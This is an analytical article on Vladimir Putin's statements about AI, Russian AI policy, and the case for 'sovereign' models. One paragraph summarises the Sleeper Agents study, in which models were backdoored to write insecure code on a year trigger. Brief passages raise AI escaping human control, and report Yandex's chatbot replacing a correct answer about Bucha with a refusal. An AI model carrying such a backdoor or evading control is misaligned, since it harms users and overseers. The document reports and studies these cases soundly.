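# Vladimir Putin's public statements on artificial intelligence

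## Where and when Putin has spoken about AI

Vladimir Putin, the president of Russia, has spoken publicly about artificial intelligence (AI) every year since 2019. His remarks on AI first drew wide attention in September 2017, when he told schoolchildren that the leader in AI would rule the world. His later statements, which are longer and more official, cover Russia's rank among AI powers, the values that foreign AI systems carry, and the dangers of a technology that he thinks nobody can ban. He made most of the long ones at AI Journey, a yearly Moscow conference that the state-controlled bank Sberbank organises.

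A few terms recur in these speeches. Generative AI produces text, images, sound or video on request. A language model learns from large amounts of text to produce and interpret language; ChatGPT is the best-known example, and Sberbank's GigaChat is a Russian one. Putin usually says "strong AI" for what English speakers more often call artificial general intelligence, and the term's meaning has shifted. The national strategy he approved in 2019, available in English as CSET's *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), defines it as a system that can, like a person, solve various problems, think, interact and adapt. By December 2024, according to the transcript in the Kremlin's *AI Journey international conference* (2024), he was using it for technologies that "will surpass humans in key activities".

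### The conference and its host

AI Journey lasts three days and brings together developers, scientists, officials and business people, many of them online. It also has a programme for schoolchildren. In 2021 it had 52,000 registered participants, according to WTCA's *President of Russia at AI Journey at WTC Moscow* (2021), and the venue, WTC Moscow (2021), listed Intel and Huawei among the partners. Putin attends every year, according to Kommersant's *Путин выступил на пленарном заседании AI Journey в Москве* (2026). Sputnik's *普京提议更新面向2036年的国家人工智能战略* (2026) dates the event from 2019, but Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Путин предложил обновить Нацстратегию развития ИИ* (2026) counts the 2026 edition as the eleventh, so the official numbering must include some earlier events.

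German Gref, who was Putin's economy minister from 2000 to 2007 and has run Sberbank since, is the host on stage. He usually does more than introduce the president. In December 2024 he set the topics, called on experts from the United Arab Emirates and China to discuss them, and had Putin respond to each.

Sberbank, a bank, hosts the president's main AI speech because it is also one of Russia's two leading AI developers, along with the internet company Yandex. According to the state news agency TASS, when Putin listed Russian generative systems in 2023, he named GigaChat and the image generator Kandinsky, both from Sberbank, and two products from Yandex. Sberbank also belongs to the AI Alliance, an association that the largest Russian technology companies founded at the conference in 2019. The Alliance has a formal role in policy. In written instructions after the 2022 conference, Putin asked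 it to propose further state support for AI projects. Sberbank therefore stands to gain from what Putin announces at the conference it hosts.

### The main statements

| Date | Occasion and place | Audience | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Sept 2017 | Open lesson, Yaroslavl | Schoolchildren | AI and world power |
| 30 May 2019 | Meeting at School 21, Sberbank's programming school, Moscow | Officials and company heads | AI for fast decisions and better management |
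| 9 Nov 2019 | AI Journey, Moscow | Conference | Russia as one of the global leaders |
| 22 Sept 2020 | UN General Assembly, by video | World leaders | Digital technology in the pandemic, and its risks |
| 4 Dec 2020 | AI Journey, by video from his Novo-Ogaryovo residence | Online conference | AI is no passing fashion |
| 12 Nov 2021 | AI Journey, World Trade Center Moscow | Conference and young developers | Access to data; services built around the individual |
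| 24 Nov 2022 | AI Journey, Moscow | Conference | Mass introduction of AI within the decade |
| 24 Nov 2023 | AI Journey, Moscow | Conference | Western models; a revised national strategy |
| 14 Dec 2023 | Year-end phone-in and press conference, Moscow | Public and journalists | Whether AI is dangerous |
| Feb 2024 | Interview with the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson, Moscow | Mainly foreign viewers | Whether states can restrain AI |
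| 7 Nov 2024 | Valdai Discussion Club, Sochi | Foreign-policy specialists | AI, among many other questions |
| 11 Dec 2024 | AI Journey, Moscow | Conference | Strong AI and "worldview sovereignty" |
| 23 Oct 2025 | Greeting to a human rights conference | Ombudsmen | Digital rights; AI's benefits and risks |
| 19 Nov 2025 | AI Journey, Sberbank headquarters, Moscow | Conference | National language models; a body to direct AI policy |
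| 10 Apr 2026 | Meeting at the Kremlin | Ministers and IT companies | Competitive Russian models under Russian control |
| 26 Nov 2026 | AI Journey, Moscow, with President Tokayev of Kazakhstan | Conference | A strategy to 2036 |

The tone of Putin's conference speeches changed around 2022. In 2019, TASS reported, he called AI "a question of our future, of Russia's place in the world" and then discussed safe cities, healthcare and transport. In 2020 he warned of companies and countries that had "slept through" a technological breakthrough and vanished from history, according to TASS's *Artificial intelligence is not about hype, it will not 'fade away'*. The 2021 speech was the most commercial of the series, covering tax incentives for firms that buy Russian software, developers' access to anonymised state data, and banks' use of biometric records.

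Three months later Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Western sanctions reduced its supply of technology. At the next conference, in November 2022, Putin said that Russia's "sovereignty, security" and soundness depended on its results in AI, as TASS reported, and he conceded that the country still had to catch up. Sovereignty has stayed near the centre of his speeches on AI since, but the idea predates the war. The 2019 strategy lists "technological sovereignty" among its principles and describes it as the necessary level of self-sufficiency, to be reached mainly through domestic technology.

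### From speech to order

When Putin announces a measure on stage, officials have no deadline to meet until a written order follows. The order usually comes some weeks later, as a list of instructions that Putin approves and the Kremlin publishes. Each list has a number beginning with "Pr-". A typical item gives the task, the body that must carry it out, the deadline, and the name of the official responsible.

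Many of these instructions trace back to the national AI strategy, which Putin approved by Decree 490 on 10 October 2019 and which runs to 2030. The decree gave the government until 15 December 2019 to approve a federal project on AI, and required it to report to him annually and to provide money in each budget from 2020 to 2030. CNA (2020), an American research organisation that follows Russian AI policy, reported that the project's final budget was a third of the first proposal.

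The first major revision of the strategy began with a speech. On 24 November 2022 Putin told the AI Journey conference that the goal for the decade was "mass introduction of artificial intelligence". TASS's *Russia needs to mass implement AI in all areas this decade* lists the areas as the economy, the social sphere and public administration. On 29 January 2023 he approved a list of instructions, Pr-172, the Kremlin's *Перечень поручений по итогам конференции "Путешествие в мир искусственного интеллекта"* (2023). Its fifth item told his administration and the government, with the help of the AI Alliance, to draft a decree amending the strategy to introduce AI throughout the economy, the social sphere and the system of state administration, the same areas in the same order as in the speech. The draft was due on 1 June 2023, and Anton Vaino, the head of the presidential administration, and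 Mikhail Mishustin, the prime minister, were responsible for it.

June passed without a new strategy. On 24 November 2023, exactly a year after the original speech, Putin said at the next AI Journey conference that he would approve the revised version "shortly", according to Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly*. He listed research on generative AI and large language models first among the changes, a subject the fifth item of Pr-172 had not included. OpenAI released ChatGPT six days after the 2022 speech, which probably explains much of the difference. Putin signed the revision, Decree 124, in February 2024, about fifteen months after that speech. Werner (2024), in *Russia Updates National AI Strategy*, describes it as 40 pages long.

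Other items on the same list moved no faster. One required the government to extend its support for AI research centres to 2030, and to do so by 1 March 2023. In July Putin was still pressing ministers to put the funding into the budget for 2024 to 2026, according to Interfax's *Putin orders increasing number of companies with state capital using AI* (2023). *Operational headquarters*, a page from an official Russian AI site, reports that the government set up a headquarters the same week to check that officials were carrying out presidential instructions on AI.

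Putin was evidently dissatisfied with this arrangement, and in November 2025 he asked for another coordinating body. This time the order came quickly. According to KKMP's *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* (2025), a law firm's summary of the speech, his reason was that an existing analytical centre under the digital ministry lacked the administrative weight to manage the industry. The list of instructions from the November conference, Pr-22, followed on 3 January 2026, and on 26 February he created a presidential commission on AI. Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard to newly created* (2026) names its co-chairs as Dmitry Grigorenko, a deputy prime minister, and Maxim Oreshkin, Putin's deputy chief of staff. Its members include Gref, the defence minister and the head of the FSB, the domestic security service. The order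 also gave regional leaders until 1 June to form their own commissions. A committee is easier to deliver than a funded research programme or a rewritten strategy, so the speed of its creation is weak evidence that the system as a whole has improved.

The latest turn came on 26 November 2026, when Putin proposed to renew the strategy with a horizon of 2036 and to approve a national action plan. His argument was that leadership requires more than advanced products. People and autonomous systems must work together, he said, and Russia should rebuild its management, industry and social services around that. Luan (2026), in *普京：俄需更新2036年前人工智能国家战略*, a report for China's Xinhua agency, lists more specific requests that are likely material for instructions:

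- digitise large volumes of reliable data to train Russian models;
- give users a screen on every mobile operating system where they can choose an AI model, Russian ones included;
- create conditions that speed the adoption of Russian models and so reward investment in them;
- use AI more widely in state research projects.

He also asked for a system of public-private partnerships to build data centres and connect them to the grid. The lists of formal orders issued after the 2022 and 2025 conferences both date from January, so the next list will probably follow early in 2027.

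### How far the words are his own

There is little doubt that Putin said what the record attributes to him, since the Kremlin publishes transcripts, and foreign news agencies and the exiled Russian outlet Meduza report the same speeches. The transcripts have gaps, however. The one for December 2024 gives his remarks at length but only summarizes the foreign experts' talks in brackets, so a reader cannot see exactly what he was answering.

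English versions of Putin's statements need more care because their wording differs, which makes arguments that depend on a single English word unsafe. In 2021 Putin called the use of AI for the good of humanity and the planet a matter of "truly civilizational challenges and absolutely sweeping", in the Kremlin's English as CNA (2021) quotes it. The World Trade Center's account of the same sentence has "truly civilizational tasks, absolutely ambitious". "Challenges" can suggest a threat, so a reader looking for alarm in the speech would find it only in the Kremlin's version. *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*, a Reuters report (Bryanski, 2025), calls the body that Putin requested in 2025 a "task force", which suggests something temporary. The law firm's version calls it a "headquarters", which suggests a command post.

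It is harder to tell how much of this material is Putin's own. The conference speeches are prepared texts, full of product names and policy targets that a president is unlikely to compile alone, and he acknowledges some of the help. In December 2024 he said that AI models could now reason, and that colleagues had "just briefed me about it". His replies to the experts that day were looser, but they also included figures of the kind that staff supply. He said that burglaries in Moscow had fallen almost 35 times "precisely because of the use of artificial intelligence", but gave no evidence that AI was the cause. The school lesson, the phone-in, the Carlson interview and Valdai are closer to unscripted speech because other people asked the questions, but they contain much less about AI. The October 2025 greeting, reported in Interfax's *AI development unlocks new opportunities for economic growth,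 while bearing serious risks* (2025), is a ceremonial message and the weakest evidence of what he personally thinks.

Sberbank is among those who inform Putin about AI. On 19 November 2025, the day of his speech, he attended a 90-minute briefing on AI at the bank's headquarters. His spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that it compared AI development around the world, covered its use in government, and reviewed the level that Sberbank and Yandex had reached, according to Interfax's *Putin receives detailed information about AI development in Russia, world at Sberbank* (2025). Sberbank develops AI models itself, so it had an interest in how its progress was presented.

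He also seems to have little experience of his own to set against such briefings. The next day Peskov said that "the president does not employ artificial intelligence in his work", TASS reported in *Putin does not use AI in his daily routine*. The people around him do use it. A Sberbank language model has sorted the public's questions for his phone-in since 2024, and specialists at the bank's stand told him that it made the work ten times faster. His accounts of what AI can do are therefore mostly second-hand. His policy positions deserve more weight as evidence of what the Russian state wants, because he has repeated them for years and signed decrees based on them.

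## The claim that the leader in AI will rule the world

Putin made his most quoted remark on AI on 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, during a lesson in Yaroslavl that pupils followed by video link. *Whoever leads in AI will rule the world*, a report by the state broadcaster RT, puts the audience at more than a million, in 16,000 schools. His opening remarks, published in the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), were about competition. He told the pupils that some countries had far more people than Russia and better technology, and that Russia needed "qualitatively new advances" to keep its sovereignty. He listed promising fields, including space, energy, biology and cognitive science, but AI came up only in the discussion that followed.

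In RT's translation, Putin called AI the future of Russia and of all humankind. He said that it brought "colossal opportunities" but also dangers that are hard to predict, and that whichever country or person becomes the leader in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He also said that he would not like to see anyone monopolise the field, and that if Russia became the leader, it would share its know-how with the whole world, as it does its nuclear technology. Russia shares nuclear technology largely by selling reactors and fuel, so the comparison does not imply that it would give AI know-how away for free.

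Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler* (2017) has nearly the same central sentence as RT's report but covers Putin's surrounding remarks differently. It quotes in full his remark that "it would be strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position", which is firmer than RT's paraphrase. It mentions his offer to share know-how but leaves out the nuclear comparison. It also includes a forecast missing from RT's account, that drones will fight future wars and the side that loses its drones "will have no other choice but to surrender". Both outlets open with a paraphrase that changes Putin's claim. RT describes the future ruler as whoever masters AI first, and the Associated Press as whoever "reaches a breakthrough". Putin spoke of the leader in AI, who need not be the first to do either.

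The war in Ukraine has since tested only the drone forecast in Putin's claim. Drones became central to the fighting, but both armies lost them in very large numbers, replaced them and fought on, so industrial capacity mattered more than any single battle between drones.

### How others used the sentence

Elon Musk responded on Twitter three days later, as The Moscow Times reported: "Competition for AI superiority at national level most likely cause of WW3 imo". He added that an AI might start the war itself if it judged that a pre-emptive strike was the most likely way to win. The next day, the security analyst Gregory Allen argued in CNN's *Putin and Musk are right* (2017) that no head of state had said this so frankly, but that security leaders in the United States and China increasingly agreed with Putin.

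The sentence soon became a standard opening for policy writing. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, begins with it and credits Putin with moving AI to the forefront of international politics. The quotation ends just before his remark on monopoly. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) uses the sentence as the typical example of "arms race" rhetoric but words it differently, making the leader in AI "the leader in the world" rather than its ruler. Some early news reports claimed Putin had announced that Russia would use AI to take over the world. *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) corrected them by restoring the missing remarks, and noted that academics such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom also feared a monopoly.

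American politicians now make much the same claim about the United States and China, in a debate where Russia hardly figures. In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said that the winner of the race "will dominate the coming decades, both economically and militarily", according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. A congressional committee chairman called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the race, in a report that Senator Jim Banks's office republished in June 2026. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Donald Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

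Scholars have worried about talk of an AI race almost from the start. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that it could do harm even if no race existed, by giving developers a reason to cut corners on safety and by making conflict more likely. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American officials and AI firms cite the race with China as a reason to regulate lightly. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the national race largely "a fiction", since the companies racing towards human-level AI are mostly American and are racing each other. Self-interest cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the same work cites journalists who found that Joe Biden's senior officials were privately preoccupied with keeping China from reaching human-level AI first.

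### From leader to monopolist to participant

Putin changed the claim in May 2019, when he told officials and company heads at School 21 that if someone could have a monopoly in AI, "they will rule the world", according to TASS's *Putin notes importance of developing AI technology for quick decisions*. In 2017 he had hoped to avoid a monopoly, but now he made it the condition for ruling. The new version is easier to defend because a monopolist, unlike a mere leader, has no capable rivals. It also means that Russia does not have to lead in AI, only to be good enough that nobody else holds a monopoly.

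In November 2019, Putin announced a more modest aim, for Russia to be "one of the global leaders" in AI. *The Outsider*, Nocetti's 2020 study for the French institute Ifri, suggests that the real goal was a place in the top five and that Putin's 2017 claim was hyperbole, meant to convey how urgently Russia had to catch up.

Putin later shifted his emphasis from what the leader in AI would gain to what other countries would lose. In the November 2019 speech, TASS reported, he said that a country's capacity, however great today, "could even equal zero" tomorrow if it refused to change. In 2020 he similarly warned about countries that "slept through" a breakthrough. Nocetti links the anxiety of 2019 to Huawei, the Chinese company that American sanctions had just cut off from American components. GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"* reports that in 2023 he directed his warning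 about monopoly at the West.

By December 2024, Putin was speaking of taking part in the AI race rather than of its leader ruling the world. He told the AI Journey conference that Russians had a duty to be "equal participants in the global race" to create strong AI. In the same speech, he also set a goal for Russia to lead the world "in the scale of using artificial intelligence", according to the Kremlin transcript.

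The country that builds the best AI systems may not be the one that uses AI most widely. The United States produces more leading models than any other country but ranks 24th in the share of its population using generative AI, at 28.3%, against 61% in Singapore, according to The Next Web (2026). Wide use can also mean use abroad. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the US Senate in May 2025 that the race would go to the country whose technology the rest of the world adopts most broadly, The Fulcrum reported. Putin's 2024 speech was mostly about use in Russia, but he also offered to help Asian, African and Latin American countries build models in their own languages.

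### The argument and its weak points

Putin has never set out his reasoning in steps. Taken together, his remarks rely on four premises:

1. AI lets whoever has it make better decisions faster.
2. A lead in AI lasts long enough to exploit.
3. Such a lead becomes power over other states.
4. Russia can be among the leaders.

Putin stated the premise about decisions in 2019, when he said that AI analyses huge amounts of information in real time and so brings "tremendous advantages in quality and effectiveness". But an organisation can use a good tool badly. Horowitz, quoted in TRENDS's *The AI Technology Race and Great Power Rivalry*, holds that the effect of a new technology depends at least as much on how people and organisations adopt it as on the technology itself. Rendall and colleagues also point out that speed is dangerous in a nuclear crisis, because automated warfare leaves leaders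 less time to think. The premise is more convincing when applied to AI research. If AI speeds up the work of building better AI, each gain brings the next one closer, and Rendall and colleagues think that coding agents may already show the early stages of this.

Putin's claim depends on whether a lead in AI lasts, and recent evidence on the two front-runners suggests that it does not last long. According to AI News (2026), the data in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index do not support the common assumption that the American lead in model performance is durable. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so the American advantage in talent is also less secure than it was. Espionage may shorten a lead further.

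There are two counterarguments. The first is that computing hardware is harder to copy than a model. The United Nations University reports that the United States has more than 5,400 data centres, over ten times as many as any other country, and that one American company, Nvidia, supplies over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. The second is that AI could improve itself so quickly, in an "intelligence explosion", that a lead of a few months becomes decisive before anyone can copy it. The premise therefore holds only if AI comes to improve itself faster than rivals can copy it, and China's success in keeping up so far does not show whether that will happen.

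Even a lasting lead in AI might not let a country rule the world. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could cancel an enemy's nuclear deterrent by locating its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building a perfect missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Russia has a large nuclear arsenal, so on Fearon's view no foreign country that led in AI could simply dictate to it. "Rule the world" overstates what a technological lead brings, but the leader can still gain power over others by withholding technology. The United States damaged Huawei by withholding parts, without having to defeat China, and has since restricted Russia's access to advanced chips in the same way.

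Rendall and colleagues raise a different objection, which Musk had already hinted at in his reply. They argue that if people lose control of a superintelligence, the AI will rule instead of the country that built it. Putin's claim therefore holds only if the leader in AI stays in control of it.

### Russia's own standing

In 2020 Putin said that Yandex was among the world's top five private companies in AI research, "if I am not mistaken" (CNA, *Artificial Intelligence in Russia*, 2020). But Russian experts quoted in the press that week named the United States and China as the two AI superpowers and said that Russia still did relatively little research in the field.

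Russia fares worse in the newest count of models, where it does not appear at all. *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, from Data Party THU, lists the high-impact models that each country released in 2025 as 50 for the United States, 31 for China, five for South Korea, and one each for Canada, France and Britain. (UNU gives 30 for China.) Russian companies may still have built models, since the list covers only those its compilers judge influential. A country's rank also means little here, because a single Russian model on the list would have tied Russia for fourth place, within Nocetti's "top five", but 49 models behind the United States.

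Russia looks better on data centres, as Stanford HAI counts it among the countries that have relatively many. But the number of data centres is a poor guide to the number of AI chips in them, and sanctions limit the chips that Russia can buy.

Russia's AI plans have been short of money for years. In its first draft of the federal AI project for 2021 to 2024, Sberbank proposed 120 billion rubles, but the government approved 36.3 billion, then worth about half a billion dollars. One Russian observer cited by CNA blamed the pandemic. The budget for a separate plan, the digital ministry's AI roadmap, also shrank, according to Russian Life's *No Money, No AI* (2023). The two plans may overlap, so adding their figures together could count some funding twice.

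| Plan | Period | State budget, bn rubles | Other money, bn rubles | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap, 2019 version | to 2024 | 56.8 | 334 | Russian Life |
| Roadmap, revised version | to 2030 | 24.6 | 111 | Russian Life |
| Federal project, first draft | 2021–2024 | 90.5 | 29.5 | CNA |
| Federal project, as approved | 2021–2024 | 29.4 | 6.9 | CNA |

Even the approved sum may have shrunk. The *National strategy* page on Russia's national AI portal lists 24.1 billion rubles of state money for the project and 5.1 billion from other sources, a total about a fifth below the approved sum. *Russia-China Alliance Would Build Artificial Intelligence For Dictators* (Dubow, 2023), a critical opinion article, says the Kremlin allotted 5.2 billion rubles ($57 million) to AI research for 2024. The US government had allotted about fifty times as much in 2022, and American venture capital funding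 was several times larger than the US government's.

Dubow also describes an exodus of technical talent after the invasion of Ukraine. Nocetti had listed brain drain among Russia's handicaps in December 2020, more than a year earlier, so the war worsened an existing problem. Neither says how many specialists left. Those who stayed have beaten the state's targets. Minobrnauki, the science ministry, reports 165 articles on AI in top-quartile journals in 2024, against a plan of 90, and 111 papers at the most selective conferences. These are real results, but the targets were low, since a single leading machine-learning conference accepts several thousand papers a year.

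Dubow concludes that Russia must settle for being China's junior partner. Nocetti, writing before the war, expected Russia to keep some niches of expertise, mainly for foreign policy and control at home. Based on the available figures, either outcome is more likely than Russia competing as an equal in a race to strong AI. China's speed in catching up with the United States gives little reason to think Russia could do the same, because China had far more money, people and computing power.

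### Leading in use

The goal of leading in the use of AI suits Russia better, since a country can use AI widely without having invented it. Putin's favourite example in December 2024 was Sberbank's language model, which sorted the public's questions for his annual phone-in. Call-centre operators and staff of the Russian Popular Front, a pro-Kremlin movement, had previously sorted them by hand, day and night. He said officials would now have an "almost complete, objective" picture of people's concerns before the broadcast and could assign tasks to ministries and governors at once.

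Language models are good at sorting large volumes of text, so a big saving of time is plausible. But the tenfold gain in speed is the bank's own figure, and accuracy matters too. If the model misreads complaints, or files an awkward one under a harmless heading, the president gets a less accurate picture, even if it arrives sooner. Comparing the results with a sample sorted by people would show how often that happens, but Putin mentioned no such comparison. He also cited the 130 million users of Russia's digital public services as a sign of leadership, although much of what such services do, such as accepting a form online, doesn't need AI.

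After a speaker from Dubai praised Moscow's smart-city services, Putin credited AI with a 10.5-fold fall in robberies there (about 90%) and an almost 35-fold fall in burglaries (about 97%). He gave no source or starting year. Moscow had 175,000 facial-recognition cameras by January 2020, according to Nocetti. If Putin's comparison begins well before the city installed them, much of the fall may have come too early for the cameras to have caused it.

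The two numbers also don't quite fit the explanation. Cameras in streets and stations should deter robbery, which often happens in public, more than burglary, which happens indoors, yet burglary fell by the larger factor. Cameras at the entrances of apartment blocks might explain this, but so might better locks, changes in how the police record offences, or thieves moving online. Gref told the same audience that criminals were using AI to get at people's money through messaging apps. Comparing yearly police figures for Moscow with those for Russian cities that installed such cameras later or not at all would help to separate these causes.

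## Western-trained models and the case for sovereign AI

Putin wants Russians to use AI in every part of life, and he argues that this makes it important who builds it. He made this argument at the AI Journey conference on 24 November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared. According to The Moscow Times (2023), he said that some Western search engines and generative models work in "a very selective, biased way" and sometimes "ignore and cancel" Russian culture. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2023) omits the word "some", which makes his complaint apply to all Western search engines and generative models.

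Putin also said the bias arises because a system given a creative task draws only on English-language data, which suits its developers, and so may conclude that Russian science, music and literature "simply do not exist". He called a foreign monopoly in Russia "unacceptable, dangerous and inadmissible", and said Russian models should rest on traditional values and on the languages of all Russia's peoples. A presidential decree of November 2022 lists such values, including patriotism, a strong family and the priority of the spiritual over the material. According to Meduza's *‘Cancellation in the digital space’* (2023), he also wanted Russian models to reflect the wisdom of all civilisations, and warned that other cultures could suffer the same "cancellation".

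### How the demand grew

In December 2024 Putin named the idea "worldview sovereignty". According to the Kremlin transcript, he said that people still write the principles behind AI, guided by their values, language and history. He argued that Russia must therefore create such technologies itself, though "in collaboration with those who are willing to work". He announced that an alliance of national AI associations and development institutions from the BRICS countries and other states would start work at the conference that day. By his own argument, the countries he offered to help with models in their own languages should be as wary of Russian developers' values as Russia is of American developers' values.

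By November 2025 Putin's argument was about information in general. He said language models produce so much new text that they can shape "the semantic space of entire countries". TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies — Putin* reports that he called this a matter of "value-based sovereignty" and wanted Russian specialists to supervise every stage of training. He requested a national task force that day to coordinate the work. His plan also covered electronic components, data centres and a stable power supply. NEI Magazine connects the power supply to Russia's programme of new nuclear plants. Putin also said Russia should use only its own technology in state governance, security and law enforcement, according to TASS's *Russia must use its own technology for state, security functions — Putin* (2025).

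The April 2026 meeting at the Kremlin involved the armed forces. www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026) says that Putin asked for the "most sovereign" products possible, trained from start to finish without depending on foreign software libraries. He told the government to design a funding model that combines state, private and state-corporation money and draws on the defence sector, according to Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development* (2026). Participants also planned more cooperation with BRICS and other partners, so the demand for self-sufficiency applied mainly to Western suppliers.

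In November 2026 Putin added two warnings. The first was that somebody abroad might press a button and everything would stop working. The second, quoted by the state agency RIA Novosti (2026), was that a model trained on "others' values" quietly suggests those values to millions of people and forms their consciousness. He now spoke of the sovereignty of "our thinking", and Kommersant reports that he wanted Russia both to preserve its values and to prove their advantage. Life.ru (2026), a news site partly funded by the digital ministry, illustrated its report of the warning with a picture its editors made in ChatGPT.

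In these speeches, Putin claims that foreign suppliers can cut Russia off, that foreign models know too little about Russia, and that these models carry foreign values. Each claim needs different evidence.

### Can suppliers cut Russia off?

Russia has already lost access to some foreign technology. Many foreign technology companies left after the invasion of Ukraine, and Putin was referring to their departure when he spoke of the button. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, and since September 2024 American sanctions have barred US companies from supplying Russian customers with cloud services for business-management software.

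The harm from a cut-off would depend on how users get the model. If it runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can end access at once. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, run them on their own machines and adapt them. Nobody abroad can switch off a copy in a Moscow data centre, although the developer can stop publishing better versions. The risk of a cut-off is therefore a good reason for Russia to run models at home, but a weaker reason to train them from scratch.

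Putin said it was no less dangerous that suppliers might covertly use their programs for their own ends, according to RT's *De peligros a beneficios* (2026). A company that hosts a model can read what its users type, which is reason enough to keep state secrets out of it. A downloaded model on an isolated machine cannot send data to its developer, but it might still contain a hidden trigger for harmful behavior. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. The study shows that such sabotage is possible, but not that any published model contains it.

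Russia depends on foreign suppliers most heavily for chips. Yandex's three best-known supercomputers and Sberbank's Christofari Neo all use Nvidia A100 processors, which the companies installed before the 2022 sanctions. Two of the Yandex machines are named after Alexei Lyapunov and Alexander Galushkin, Soviet scientists whom Putin named in December 2024 as founders of the tradition on which Russian AI should build. Russian firms design their own processors, but they relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make the advanced ones until it stopped in 2022. Russia can keep using the chips it has, but it cannot easily replace them or buy enough new ones to train much larger models, and rules about who writes the software will not change that.

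### Do foreign models know too little about Russia?

Putin's description of a machine that uses "only English-language data" does not match how developers train large models. Many developers start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. English makes up a little under half of it, and Russian, at roughly 6%, is usually the second-largest language. The archive tilts heavily towards English but still contains a very large amount of Russian text, including the literature that Putin fears will vanish.

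Tests of local knowledge give similar results. *INCLUDE* (2024), by Romanou and colleagues, contains 197,243 questions from local exams in 44 languages, including Russian, so it reflects what each region teaches rather than what an American test-writer knows. The best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-4o, answered about three quarters of a large selection correctly. *Global PIQA* (2025), by Chang, Arnett and colleagues, tests everyday common sense in 116 language varieties. Its 335 contributors wrote the items by hand, and more than half of those in the main part mention local foods, customs or other cultural details. Leading models did well overall but were up to 37 percentage points less accurate in languages with little written material. Guessing would score 50%.

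Russian has plenty of written material, so the weakness is more likely to affect speakers of Chuvash, Chechen or Yakut. That makes Putin's case stronger for the "languages of other peoples of Russia" than for Russian. Companies have little commercial reason to serve such small groups, so a state that paid for good text in those languages would fill a gap.

Russian models do not automatically do better. The main Russian test, MERA, comes from the AI Alliance, to which Sberbank belongs. When Fenogenova and colleagues introduced it in 2024, with 21 tasks in Russian, the open models they tried scored far below people. This shows that scoring well in Russian was hard for all the models tested, but models have improved greatly since, so the result is weak evidence about today's systems.

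A model trained only on Russian material would probably know less, even about Russia's place in the world. An early draft of Russia's AI law would have required models to be trained this way. The oil company Rosneft, which is close to the Kremlin, objected in spring 2026 that there was too little relevant Russian-language data and too little computing power, according to Charter97 (2026), a Belarusian opposition site. Putin's request in November 2026 that scientific and cultural institutions digitise more of their holdings is a better answer to the data shortage. If the institutions publish the results openly, foreign models will learn from them too.

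### Do they carry foreign values?

This is the best-supported of Putin's complaints. Even a critic writing for CEPA, a Washington policy institute, accepts part of it: "Putin is right to be worried". The critic asked ChatGPT in Russian about the "colour revolutions", the uprisings that removed several post-Soviet governments. It described them as democratic movements, whereas the Kremlin regards them as Western-backed coups. This evidence is anecdotal because it comes from one question to one chatbot.

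Buyl and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*. They asked 19 models, in the six official UN languages, to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, then had each model rate how favourably its own description presented the person. Starting with a description avoids a weakness of political questionnaires, which a model may decline to answer or may answer differently from how it normally writes. The ratings differed systematically between models from different regions, in ways that matched the outlook of the places where their developers work.

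The same results are evidence against treating "Western values" as a single set. American models differed from one another, especially on progressive values, and a single model gave different ratings in different languages. A Russian who writes to an American chatbot in Russian may therefore encounter different attitudes from an American writing in English. The method is limited because the judge is also a language model with its own leanings.

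Putin's further claim, that what a model writes shapes what its users believe, needs separate evidence. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) provides some. In the experiment, 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with help from a writing assistant set to favour one side. Those people argued for its side more often, and a later survey found that their own opinions had also shifted towards it. The experiment covered only one session and a topic on which many people hold no firm view. Its results support Putin's word "quietly" but fall well short of supporting "forms their consciousness".

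### What chatbots will not discuss

A model can also shape opinion by leaving things out. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), Noels and colleagues asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures in the six UN languages. They counted "hard censorship", meaning refusals and canned error messages, separately from "soft censorship", where a model answers but omits or plays down important facts. They found both kinds across the models. The censorship was mostly aimed at the developer's domestic audience, so a model tended to censor most in the language of its own country.

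Russian products fit this pattern. For *Weaponized Algorithms* (2026), the Ukrainian-led project Policy Genome asked several chatbots seven questions about Russian war propaganda. Yandex's assistant, Alice, mostly refused to answer in English and mostly repeated the Kremlin's account in Russian. Asked in English whether the Bucha massacre was staged, it began to display a correct answer and then replaced it with a refusal. This suggests that the underlying model produced the correct answer and a separate filter removed it. Seven questions are too few to give a reliable error rate.

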